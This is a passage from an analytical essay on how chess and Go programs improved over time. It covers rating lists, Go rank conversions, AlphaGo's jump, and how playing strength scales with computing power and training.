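Other testers have continued, including CCRL, a volunteer group that publishes several rating lists. CCRL adjusts its time limits to the speed of a reference processor, so a faster test machine doesn't automatically raise the ratings. In May, Stockfish 17.1 was first on its list for fast games, with a rating of 3792 (CCRL, 2026). *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 at Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and 3829 at a related variant called Chess324. The 264-point difference doesn't mean that Stockfish is better at Fischer Random than at Chess324, because each list has its own pool of results.

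Stockfish's developers released version 19 on 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). They reported gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17 over 16, up to 46 for 18 over 17, and up to 44 for 19 over 18. These add up to 136 points, but each is a maximum gain from matches against the previous version.

Pohl (2026), an independent tester, gives each player 30 minutes plus five seconds a move. His matches start from unbalanced openings to reduce draws, and each version plays 3,000 games against Stockfish 19. He measured gains of 35, 29 and 30 points for the same three releases, or 94 in total. By 27 November 2026 a development version was another 15 points ahead, with an error margin of 9.

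Pohl set Stockfish 19's rating of 3905 by hand, so it is not evidence that the old SSDF trend is intact, even though it is close to the SSDF line. That line rises 54 points a year and reaches about 3880 when extended to September 2026. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human rating exists for programs this strong.

A better method is to join the two lists at a program that appears on both. Stockfish 16 is rated 3582 on the SSDF list and 3811 on Pohl's. Adding Pohl's later gain of 94 points to the SSDF rating puts Stockfish 19 at about 3676 on the SSDF scale. Using the developers' figures for the gain instead would put it at 3718 at most. Either way, it is more than 160 points below the extended line, and the average gain since 1984 is about 50 points a year. Stockfish 16's SSDF rating has an error margin of about 50 points, so the estimate does too.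 The estimate also assumes that gains under Pohl's conditions would carry over to the SSDF's slower games on different hardware.

### Language models

General-purpose language models can also play chess, but they need a separate plot. Their record starts decades later than that of chess programs, and from a very low level. Adding their ratings to the SSDF series would mix two lines of development and two unrelated rating scales.

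The ChessBenchLLM test rates these models on the scale that Lichess, an online chess server, uses for slow games. A model receives the current position, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning, and must reply with one move. If the move is illegal, the model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The models play one another and a set of programs with fixed ratings. These programs include Maia, a family of neural networks that imitate human players at particular levels, a stronger program called Eubos, and a player that chooses moves at random, whose rating is set at 400.

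Some early models have ratings below zero. A rating of zero is 400 points below the random player, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. Forfeits for illegal moves are probably the main cause, since poor judgement alone can hardly explain a result that bad. An early rise in a model's rating may therefore show that it has learned to follow the rules, which conventional chess programs did from the start. The test also tracks how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal.

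ChessBenchLLM has no minimum rating, because a minimum would give weak models of very different strengths the same score. It converts Lichess ratings to approximate FIDE ratings only between 1715 and 2500, the range covered by the survey behind the conversion. Most models have played relatively few games because of the cost, and results may change with the wording of the prompt. The test's author also expects the models to do worse against people than their ratings predict, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

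## Plotting Go ranks against time

Go has no equivalent of the Swedish chess list. For decades, Go programs rarely played people in tournaments, so their record comes from a few handicap matches, ranks on Go servers and, for the earliest years, guesswork. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected this evidence and concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

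### From hand-written programs to tree search

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, infers that programs had passed the level of human beginners by 1987. That date depends on estimates by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and by contributors to the wiki Sensei's Library. Fotland warned that the early data is poor.

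Handicap matches are better evidence because the size of the handicap gives a rank directly. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* describes an example from the end of 1997, when Handtalk, then the world's leading program, played three young Taiwanese trainees, each about as strong as an amateur 6 dan. Handtalk received 11 stones in each game and won two of the three. Eleven stones count as 10.5 ranks, which puts the program between 5 and 6 kyu, and the site rounds this to 6 kyu. Three games are too few to settle a rank, and the site treats the two wins only as mild evidence that Handtalk was no weaker than 7 kyu, and the loss as mild evidence that it was no stronger than 5 kyu.

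The Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, ended with matches of this kind and offered bigger prizes for winning with fewer stones. Grace estimates that the programs improved by a bit under a stone a year, but unevenly. In one year the record fell from 17 stones to 13, and over another three years it didn't change. The prize rules partly explain this unevenness, since the handicap could only fall two stones at a time.

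From about 2000 to 2006, faster computers did little to improve Go programs, according to computer-go.info, although chess programs could use the extra power to look further ahead. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, gave Go programs a way to use that power. A program using it plays many trial games from the current position to the end, with partly random moves, and devotes more of them to moves that have led to wins. With more processors, it can play more trial games.

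From 2009 to 2013, a version of the Japanese program Zen gained close to one dan a year on KGS, an online Go server. Zen reached 5 dan there in 2011, on a 26-core machine. Grace cautions that programs on KGS can run on any hardware and tend to use more powerful machines for important tournaments, so part of the gain came from bigger computers.

The highest KGS ranks then rose more slowly until a burst in the few months before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay Miles Brundage wrote just before the match. Programmers had begun to add deep neural networks in late 2014. By January 2016 an experimental version of Zen had briefly held 7 dan, and Facebook's program darkfmcts3 had a solid 5 dan, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier.

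### The AlphaGo versions

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. A later version called Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals around New Year 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself.

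None of these games had a handicap, so they don't give a rank directly. However, DeepMind published Elo ratings, and *Revised European go ratings* (gennan, 2017) converted them into professional dan grades: 7 for the version that beat Fan Hui, 12 for the one that beat Lee Sedol, 18 for Master and 20 for Zero. Human professional grades stop at 9, so most of these are extrapolations. The table converts every program's grade to the amateur scale using the European Go Database's spacing, which sets the first professional grade equal to amateur 7 dan and adds 0.3 ranks for each grade above it.

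| Date | Program | Rank | Ranks gained per year since Handtalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | Handtalk | 6 kyu | – |
| 2011 | Zen | 5 dan | 0.7 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo (Fan Hui match) | 8.8 dan | 0.8 |
| January 2016 | Zen, experimental version | 7 dan | 0.7 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (Lee Sedol match) | 10.3 dan | 0.8 |
| December 2016 | AlphaGo Master | 12.1 dan | 0.9 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 12.7 dan | 0.9 |

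Over 20 years the average was close to Grace's one stone a year, but the pace varied. Programs gained about 0.7 ranks a year between Handtalk and Zen's 5 dan. Zen then gained two ranks in four or five years, or about 0.4 a year. AlphaGo gained 3.9 ranks in two years.

The averages over short periods are the least certain, because an error of one rank changes a two-year average by half a rank a year but barely affects a 20-year average. The table may contain such errors because it mixes Taiwanese, KGS and European grades, and computer-go.info notes that such systems "differ considerably". The conversion of DeepMind's ratings to ranks is also uncertain, since it puts Master 1.8 ranks above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, whereas DeepMind claimed a difference of three stones.

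### What a rank is worth in Elo

In the version of the European Go Federation's formula used until April 2021, which the European Go Database sets out,

expected score of the weaker player = 1 / (1 + e^(D/a))

where D is the gap in European rating points, at 100 per rank, and e is about 2.718. The number a falls as players get stronger, from 200 at 20 kyu to 100 at 1 dan and 70 at 7 dan. The stronger player's odds are e^(D/a), which convert to

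Elo gap = 174 × D / a

One rank is therefore worth 87 Elo points at 20 kyu, 174 at 1 dan and 248 at 7 dan.

These constants probably overstate the value of a rank. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) examined 20 years of results and proposed a = (3200 − rating) / 6, while reserving the right to adjust the details before adoption. Since a now changes continuously, the Elo value of an improvement is the sum of many tiny steps:

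Elo gain = 1,042 × ln((3200 − old rating) / (3200 − new rating))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 1 dan has a European rating of 2100 and a 2 dan 2200, so that step is worth 1,042 × ln(1,100/1,000), or 99 Elo points.

| Weaker player | Chance of beating a player one rank stronger, old constants | Elo per rank | Same chance, 2020 proposal | Elo per rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 38% | 87 | 45% | 34 |
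| 10 kyu | 34% | 116 | 43% | 51 |
| 1 dan | 27% | 174 | 36% | 99 |
| 5 dan | 22% | 217 | 28% | 161 |
| 7 dan | 19% | 248 | 21% | 233 |

The two sets of constants differ by more than a factor of two for weak players and hardly at all for the strongest. Dave de Vos (gennan), the Dutch player who did the commission's analysis, found that Aleš Cieply, the creator of the original system, had noticed the same mismatch in results up to 2001. Cieply attributed it to the way most European tournaments pair their players. If he was right, the old constants may be more accurate for players who meet at random. Under both sets, a rank corresponds to more Elo points at higher levels.

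A straight line in ranks therefore bends upwards in Elo. Suppose a program starts at 11 kyu and gains one rank a year. Under the 2020 proposal, it gains 269 Elo points in the first five years, 363 in the next five and 562 in the five after that, when it reaches 5 dan. Its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a factor of 1.36 a year at first and 1.91 a year at the end. The old constants give larger gains, of about 600, 730 and 920 points, and a gentler bend.

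By the definitions for growth curves, this program's strength is superexponential, although its rank does not accelerate. Under the 2020 proposal, the growth is hyperbolic. Strength is proportional to 1 / (3200 − rating)^6, which becomes infinite at a rating of 3200, or 12 dan, and the program would reach that rating in year 22. But the curve near 12 dan is an extrapolation, because the best European players are only about 8 dan.

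One advantage of ranks is that we can check whether handicaps add up. If A gives B three stones and B gives C three stones, each gap is 2.5 ranks, so A should give C 5.5 stones. gennan found that European results fit this rule, though there are too few games with large handicaps for much confidence. The rule makes a stone a reasonable unit of head start, but it doesn't imply that each stone multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount, so "one stone a year" is not evidence of exponential growth in strength.

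The formula can also turn a match result into a rank. AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui and three of five faster informal ones. Winning eight games out of ten gives odds of 4 to 1, which correspond to a lead of 241 Elo points. A 2 dan professional such as Fan Hui has a European rating of 2730. Under the 2020 proposal, a player 241 Elo points stronger has a rating of about 2827, or 8.3 dan. This is half a rank below the figure in the table, which is good agreement for ten games at two speeds.

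### Hardware, data and staff

AlphaGo is the best candidate in either game for faster-than-exponential progress. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called its win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage thought the win was impressive but less sudden than it looked, because DeepMind had put far more resources into its program than earlier developers had.

The biggest difference was hardware. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different machines, at two seconds a move. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, its Elo rating was about 2200, only slightly above Zen and another leading program, Crazy Stone. The largest version, with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, was rated well over 3000. The chart that made AlphaGo look far ahead of its rivals used a version in between, with eight graphics processors. Crazy Stone used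 no graphics processors, and Brundage found no Go program besides AlphaGo running on more than about 36 ordinary processors.

A gain of 800 Elo points raises a 5 dan player to between 8 and 9 dan under either set of constants. The gain in strength across the range of hardware in DeepMind's test therefore equals most of the gap between Zen in 2011 and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. That version ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, while a computer Go event in November 2014 used dual-core laptops, according to computer-go.info.

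AlphaGo also differed from other strong programs in its data and staff. It learned from a large collection of human games on KGS, then improved by playing itself. Its team had 15 to 20 people, some of them experts in computer Go, whereas individuals or pairs wrote Zen, Crazy Stone and most other strong programs. Brundage also cites the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who extrapolated in 2011 that programs would pass the best humans in four years. His date was about a year too early.

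The ranks in the table support Brundage's view of the win over Fan Hui. A line from Handtalk through Zen's 5 dan, extended to October 2015, reaches about 8.2 dan. Extending Zen's own pace of one dan a year gives 9.3. AlphaGo was between the two, at 8.8. The jump looked large partly because the other programs had been falling behind the trend for several years.

By October 2017 the same lines reach only 9.7 and 11.3 dan, while AlphaGo Zero was at 12.7. This gap of 1.4 to three ranks is the clearest departure from the trend, and it came after Brundage wrote.

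### The case for a break in method

Some of the evidence in Brundage's own essay favours the method. AlphaGo's neural networks beat every existing program that used tree search, even when they played without it. Darkfmcts3 also improved rapidly with only one or two people at Facebook working on it, though it used up to 64 graphics processors, so hardware may explain part of its rise.

AlphaGo Zero removed one of the other explanations, AlphaGo's use of human games. Brundage had written that a program trained only by self-play would be more impressive, and that until one existed nobody could know how much AlphaGo owed to those games. Zero used none, and after three days of training it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol. The hardware used during play also became a weaker explanation, since Master ran on a single machine with four of Google's custom chips. But a lot of hardware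 was still needed, because self-play moves much of the computation into training. DeepMind used 5,000 such chips just to generate practice games for AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess.

The blogger srconstantin compared several fields and found that neural networks had caused clear jumps in image and speech recognition but not in Go or chess. She relied on Brundage for Go, so this isn't an independent estimate.

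It may be a mistake to ask how much of the jump each cause produced. Between 2000 and 2006 computers got faster, but Go programs hardly benefited because they lacked a method that could use the extra power. Monte Carlo tree search provided one, and neural networks provided another that suited graphics processors. Conversely, Brundage argues that AlphaGo's method would probably not have produced a superhuman player on the hardware of 10 or 20 years earlier. Because hardware and method depend on each other, a comparison on equal hardware measures the method's effect only at that level of hardware, and the result can be quite different at another.

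### After 2017

A one-off step would lift the record onto a higher line with the old slope, while a lasting change of slope would widen the gap above the old line every year. Two years of AlphaGo are too short to tell these apart, but the slowing pace within those years suggests a one-off step. AlphaGo gained 3.6 ranks a year between the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, 2.3 a year from then to Master, and about 0.8 a year from Master to Zero. An error of one professional grade would change the last figure by 0.4, but the slowdown is clear enough.

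The last step looks much larger in Elo than in ranks. Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, which implies a lead of 363 points, gained in at most ten months. On the old trend, a year of progress was worth about 120 to 220 points at Zen's level. An analyst plotting Elo would therefore conclude that Go programs were still improving much faster than before AlphaGo, while one plotting ranks would conclude that the pace had returned to normal. But the Elo figure may be too high, because matches between closely related programs can exaggerate a gain, as the tests of Stockfish 12 did in chess.

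DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match with Ke Jie, and open-source programs continued the record. Leela Zero, based on the published design of AlphaGo Zero, appeared in October 2017, and KataGo followed in 2019. In July 2020 gennan estimated that the best programs were at about 12 dan and the human world champion at about 10 dan, so a top program could give the champion a handicap of two or three stones.

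That estimate is no higher than his figure for AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. The two estimates are rough and come from different versions of his formula, so they don't show that programs got worse or stopped improving. But if programs had kept gaining two ranks a year, the best one would have reached about 18 dan by then, and nothing in the record is close to that. Measured in ranks, AlphaGo's gain looks like a one-time jump.

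It is harder to tell whether the old slope resumed. At 0.7 to 1 rank a year, programs would have reached roughly 15 dan by 2020, but gennan puts perfect play at about 13 dan. If he is right, even the old rate of progress could not have continued until 2020 on this scale.

It is therefore easier to give a lower bound for KataGo's current strength than an exact figure. The program, which anyone can download, is superhuman, and probably at least two ranks above the best human players if the 2020 estimate is sound. Its developers rate new versions by playing them against older ones, so the resulting Elo ratings only compare versions of KataGo with each other. Only handicap games against top professionals could convert those ratings into ranks.

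## Plotting ratings against computing power

The plots so far show ratings in both games against time, which combines the growth of computing power with the gain that programs get from it. Plotting ratings against computing power, on a logarithmic scale, isolates that gain.

### Why ratings follow a logarithm

A conventional chess program builds a tree of possible continuations and judges the positions at the ends of the branches. Each further level adds one move by one side and multiplies the number of positions. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn, where looking four levels ahead means examining 10,000 positions and looking six levels ahead means examining 1,000,000. Good programs skip most of the tree. David Levy and Monty Newborn, whom Grace cites, estimated in 1991 that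 searching one more level requires about six times the speed. If every level adds the same number of rating points, the rating rises by a fixed amount each time computing power is multiplied by a fixed factor, which makes the curve logarithmic. The rules of chess don't guarantee that every level adds the same number of points, so this has to be established by experiment.

The rating of a program that makes many attempts and keeps the best one also rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, but for a different reason. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove that the best of n attempts has a rating 400 × log10(n/m) above the best of m. As in the random-number game from Hilton's post, a player with twice as many attempts wins two times in three, which is a lead of 120 points. The result holds for any distribution of quality, provided that the attempts are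 independent, all come from that distribution and never tie.

Sampling of this kind gives a slope of exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, but tree search doesn't imply any particular slope.

### The exponent formula

Suppose that strength grows as a power of computing power, C:

strength = k × C^a

where k and a are constants. Converting strength to Elo gives

rating = 400 × a × log10(C) + a constant

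Doubling C adds log10(2), or 0.301, to log10(C), so it adds about 120a Elo points. To get the exponent a from a test, we divide the Elo gain per doubling by 120, or the gain per tenfold increase by 400.

| Elo per doubling | Exponent a | Expected score with twice the opponent's computing power | Computing power needed to gain 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 54% | 10,000 times as much |
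| 60 | 0.5 | 59% | 100 times as much |
| 120 | 1 | 67% | 10 times as much |

If computing power doubles every T years, strength grows by a factor of 2^(a × t/T) in t years, which is exponential growth whatever the exponent a. For example, if computing power doubles every two years and a is 0.5, strength doubles every four years and the rating rises by 30 points a year.

Better software can act like extra computing power. If we count it as part of C, strength can grow faster than exponentially only if C itself does or if the exponent keeps rising. C could do so if, for instance, developers raised their spending by a larger factor each year than the year before. A new method that is as good as four times the computing power lifts the whole line by two doublings' worth, or 120 points at an exponent of 0.5. A method that raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the line steeper, adding 12 points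 for every doubling, so its benefit is 120 points after ten doublings and 240 after twenty. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that much of the algorithmic progress in training AI models is of this kind, with larger benefits at larger scale. But a single increase in the exponent only gives a steeper straight line, so the exponent would have to keep rising for the curve to keep bending upwards.

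### Searching deeper

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, measured how much speed improved the play of his chess machine Belle by having it play itself. The two sides differed only in search depth, with one searching a level deeper. They played 20 games for each pair of neighbouring depths from three levels to nine. The three-level version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-level version, which implies a gap of 241 Elo points. The four-level version scored 5.5 against the five-level one, a gap of 168. With only 20 games per pair, either figure could easily be off by 100 points. In a second experiment, every depth from four to nine played every other.

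Grace summarises Levy and Newborn's account, in which each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above 2000, where Belle was searching more than seven levels. If each level takes six times the computing power, 200 points per level is 77 points per doubling, an exponent of 0.64. Newborn had suggested 100 points per doubling, which Ken Thompson found was right for searches of four to six levels but too high for deeper ones.

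Levy and Newborn also looked for confirmation in the historical record, and found that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points with each extra level that faster hardware allowed. Grace objects that this would attribute almost none of the improvement to eleven years of better software, which seems implausible. Most of those programs were also already rated above 2000, where Belle's gains per level had begun to fall.

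Later estimates for chess are mostly lower. The Deep Blue team planned on 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Grace compared versions of the program Rybka on CCRL's lists and concluded that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points. The SSDF's average program gained 120 points from the new machine of 2008. From this gain, Grace subtracted her estimate for four times as many processor cores and about 30 points for a move to 64-bit software, which left 0 to 30 points for cores that were twice as fast. She notes that chess forum users usually estimate 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors.

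The spread arises partly because the gain depends on how much computing power a program already has. Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, played matches against itself in which one side could examine twice as many positions per move.

| Positions per move | Gain from the doubling | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 2.5 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 1.7 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 1.1 |
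| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 0.7 |

Houdini gained 1,920 points over these 11 doublings, but no single exponent describes the gain. A straight line fits any short stretch of the curve quite well but overestimates the gains when extended to the right. We should expect some flattening as programs get closer to perfect play. "Elo per doubling" therefore means little for chess unless we know the size of the search.

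Go programs that used tree search without neural networks gained more rating points from extra computing power than chess programs did, though their gains also shrank as computing power increased. Grace reports tests of three such programs, Pachi, MoGo and FatMan, that varied the number of trial games per move. In the middle of the range, doubling the number of trial games added about 100 points, which gave a program about a 65% chance of beating the same program with half the computing power. A sixfold increase added about 260 points.

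Programs that guide their search with a neural network also play better when they search longer. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network that trained for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. It reached roughly 2400 Elo with 64 searches per move and 3251 with 100,000. If both ratings are on the same scale, which they may not be, it gained an average of 80 points for each of the 10.6 doublings in searches per move.

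### Training programs from scratch

A program like AlphaZero uses computing power to train its network and then to search during a game. To test the effect of training, researchers have to train many networks. That takes a lot of computing power for chess and Go, so they have turned to smaller games.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, a game with simple rules in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of pieces. The board can be any size, and Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play one another about 700 million times. He also had the best snapshots play the program MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, to fix the top of the rating scale.

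For each amount of training, he then took the highest rating that any snapshot had reached. On every board, this rating is flat at first, while the programs play no better than at random. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, and goes flat again at perfect play. The rise is about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power on every board. A larger board only moves the line to the right, and each one-step increase in board size multiplies the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards therefore predict results on large ones, and the prediction improves as the fit includes more small boards.

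Jones's "more memorable" version of the slope is that a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins two thirds of the games. The random-number game, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out to him, gives the same odds. Jones suggests that each Hex program might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, and that the program that picks the better strategy wins. But he treats the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

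The match isn't exact even in Hex. Neumann and Gros point out that a two-thirds win rate corresponds to an exponent of 1, while Jones's slope corresponds to about 1.3. At 500 points per tenfold increase, doubling computing power adds 150 points, enough to win about 70% of games. Hex programs therefore gained more from training than the toy model predicts, so a pool of independent strategies can't fully explain the gains.

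Jones also varied the number of positions in the search during play, from 1 to 512. With ten times as much training, a program needed only about a fifteenth as much computing during play to reach the same rating, until the search had shrunk to a single position. If a tenfold increase in training yields 500 points, a tenfold increase in computing during play therefore yields about 425. Jones had expected computing during play to be a poor substitute for training. His explanation for the result is that a search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

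Neumann and Gros found much smaller gains in Connect Four and Pentago. They trained networks of different sizes, repeated each training run six times, and calculated ratings for 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. In both games, the best rating for a given amount of training rose with an exponent of 0.55, or 66 points per doubling, until the programs approached perfect play. They don't know why ratings rose more than twice as fast in Hex. The games differ, and Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while theirs only got wider. They caution against relying on the exact exponent, because better training settings could change it, as happened with the first scaling laws for language models.

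They also measured how playing strength grows with network size when training time isn't a constraint, and found an exponent of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. Dividing 0.55 by 0.88 gives an exponent of about 0.62 for how the best network size grows with training computing power, so ten times the computing power calls for a network about four times as large. By this rule, DeepMind's networks for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the computing power used to train them. But the rule comes from two small games, and smaller networks have the advantage of choosing moves faster.

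### A possible cause in the game tree

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tried to explain why training produces a power law by looking at how often each position occurs in the programs' games. Zipf's law is a pattern first noticed in language, where the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow nearly the same rule, with a position's frequency roughly inversely proportional to its rank raised to a power of 0.8 to 1.0.

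A tree produces this pattern almost automatically. Suppose players choose at random among ten moves at every turn. Each of the ten positions after one move then appears in a tenth of all games, and each of the hundred positions after two moves appears in a hundredth. A position about ten times further down the ranking is therefore about ten times rarer. Random play in the real games gives a similar curve, so the rules seem to matter more than skill or human taste.

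The connection to strength comes from a theory about language models. In this theory, a network learns the most common tasks first and each task takes up the same amount of its capacity, so each new task is rarer than the last and helps less. If task frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, these shrinking benefits add up to a power law. AlphaZero's errors partly fit the theory. They were smallest on the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search. But the errors grew gradually as positions became rarer, whereas the theory predicts a sharp boundary between learned and unlearned tasks.

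Neumann and Gros also made the programs choose their moves less randomly. This changed the frequencies of positions, and the exponent for network size changed too. Such an intervention is better evidence than a similarity between two curves, though the relation wasn't the straight line that the theory predicts for language models.

A power law that holds over part of the range doesn't guarantee that a larger network will play better. In two other games, Checkers and Oware, larger networks played better up to a certain size and then worse, well before they reached perfect play. In both games, many different openings lead to a small set of similar endings, so late positions are unusually common. The larger networks got better at these endings and worse at the early positions that decide most games.

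### The historical record of chess and Go

Thompson and colleagues collected historical chess and Go programs and fitted a straight line to the programs' ratings against the logarithm of their computing power. Experiments on small games, by contrast, hold the method fixed while computing power grows.

The chess data cover 31 programs, from a 1957 program to Komodo in 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power came with 242 more Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The Go data consist of 104 observations from 1990 onwards. The slope was almost the same, at 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation. Both slopes correspond to an exponent of about 0.6.

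These figures probably overstate the effect of hardware alone. Computing power is the only explanatory variable in the fit, so its estimated effect includes that of any better software that arrived at the same time. In chess, computing power grew by 38% a year, which at 242 points per tenfold increase is worth 34 points a year. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, which, taken literally, leaves less than 4 points a year for six decades of programming. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing experiments in which extra computing power improved results, and the large sums that developers were willing to pay for it. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show how much of the slope is due to computing power.

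Another weakness of the Go slope is that it depends on how ranks are converted to Elo. Thompson and colleagues inferred ranks from handicap games and converted them with the European Go Federation's method. If they used the federation's usual 100 points per rank, then 246 points is about 2.5 ranks. But a rank is worth more than 100 true Elo points at most dan levels, so the agreement between chess and Go would be partly an artifact of the conversion.

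The paper contrasts these linear gains in Elo with economic theory, which usually assumes a power law between inputs and outputs. When measured as strength rather than Elo, the gains in both games do follow a power law.

### Recent work beyond board games

Two papers from 2026 apply the same method to other tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained programs at Google DeepMind to play two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To get Elo ratings without opponents, they gave every program the same set of game levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Each tenfold increase in training raised the ratings by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. Lines fitted to the ratings predicted the results of training runs up to 100 times larger well, while the raw scores were much harder to extrapolate.

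These slopes are very close to the 242 for chess and 246 for Go, but I don't take that as a sign of a universal constant.

A rating gap in these video games depends on how much the levels vary, and the chess and Go slopes include gains from software. Zheng and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect such laws in every environment.

Liu and colleagues compared their result on independent attempts with the performance of AI agents, language models that use tools and revise their own work. Four agents worked on 14 open-ended programming and research problems, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that language models process) per session. At first, several of them gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, so they were learning something from their earlier attempts. By the end of the budget, the gain on the pooled results had fallen below 400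 points for all four. Once an agent's gain fell below that level, starting afresh several times would have used the tokens better than continuing.

The table converts the main estimates to one unit.

| Evidence | What increases | Elo per doubling | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, at 200 points a level | Search speed | 77 | 0.64 |
| Deep Blue team's planning figure | Search speed | 60 | 0.5 |
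| Grace, chess | Processors | 30–60 | 0.25–0.5 |
| Grace, Go | Trial games per move | About 100, falling | About 0.8 |
| Jones, Hex | Training | About 150 | About 1.3 |
| Neumann and Gros, Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 66 | 0.55 |
| Thompson and colleagues, chess and Go | Computing power in the historical record | 73–74 | 0.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues, video games | Training | 67–73 | 0.6 |
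| Best of n independent attempts | Attempts | 120 | 1 |

Most of the exponents are below 1, so doubling the computing power usually less than doubles the odds of winning. Hex is the exception.

### Separating hardware from software

The simplest way to divide past progress between hardware and software is to multiply the number of hardware doublings by the rating gain per doubling and credit software with the rest. If chess programs gain 50 points a year, computing power doubles every two years, and each doubling adds 30 to 60 points, then hardware contributes 15 to 30 points a year, or 30% to 60% of the total. Grace concluded that the evidence for chess was very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress, and she reached a similar figure for Go. Direct comparisons confirm that software matters. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points above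 Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, argued that dividing progress into hardware and software is too coarse, because some software is better on any machine and some is better only because its programmers designed it for the larger machines of its time. He offered a prize of up to $10,000 for two experiments to separate these effects. The first would measure how many times less computing power a new program needs to match an old one running on the old program's hardware. The second would measure how many times more computing power an old program needs to match a new one running on modern hardware. If the second factor is much larger than the first, adaptation to bigger computers explains the difference.

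A forum user called Hippke, who had already tested a modern chess program at the speeds of old computers, took up the challenge with tests that included a comparison of Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer of 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one of 2013. In very quick games, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times its normal computing power, or 63 per doubling, and needed about 32 times to match Stockfish 13. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of its normal computing power, though only ten games support that figure. The two factors are almost equal, so this pair of programs shows no sign of adaptation to bigger computers.

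The gap between the two versions is 379 points on CCRL's public list and 631 in the Stockfish developers' own tests. Hippke divided the 189 points gained from faster computers by each figure and concluded that hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress. But CCRL adjusts its time limits for the speed of the machine, so its 379 points already compare the versions on equal hardware and come entirely from software. The 189 points from hardware should be added to them, which makes the total progress 568 points and hardware's share a third.

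We can also divide the progress in units of computing power. Hardware supplied a factor of 8, or three doublings, and software a factor of 32, or five doublings. Together they make eight doublings in eight years, so hardware's share is three eighths.

| Calculation | Hardware's share |
|---|---|
| 189 points out of the 379-point gap on the public list | 50% |
| 189 out of the 631-point gap in self-tests | 30% |
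| 189 out of 379 + 189 | 33% |
| 189 out of 631 + 189 | 23% |
| Three doublings out of eight | 38% |

The rating gain per doubling also connects the plot against computing power to the plot against time. If hardware and software together double effective computing power every year, and each doubling adds about 60 points, ratings should rise by about 60 points a year. The SSDF's record rose by 50 to 54 points a year. The agreement is rough, since Hippke's games were much faster than the SSDF's, but it shows how a power law with an exponent near 0.5 can produce the straight line in the chess record.

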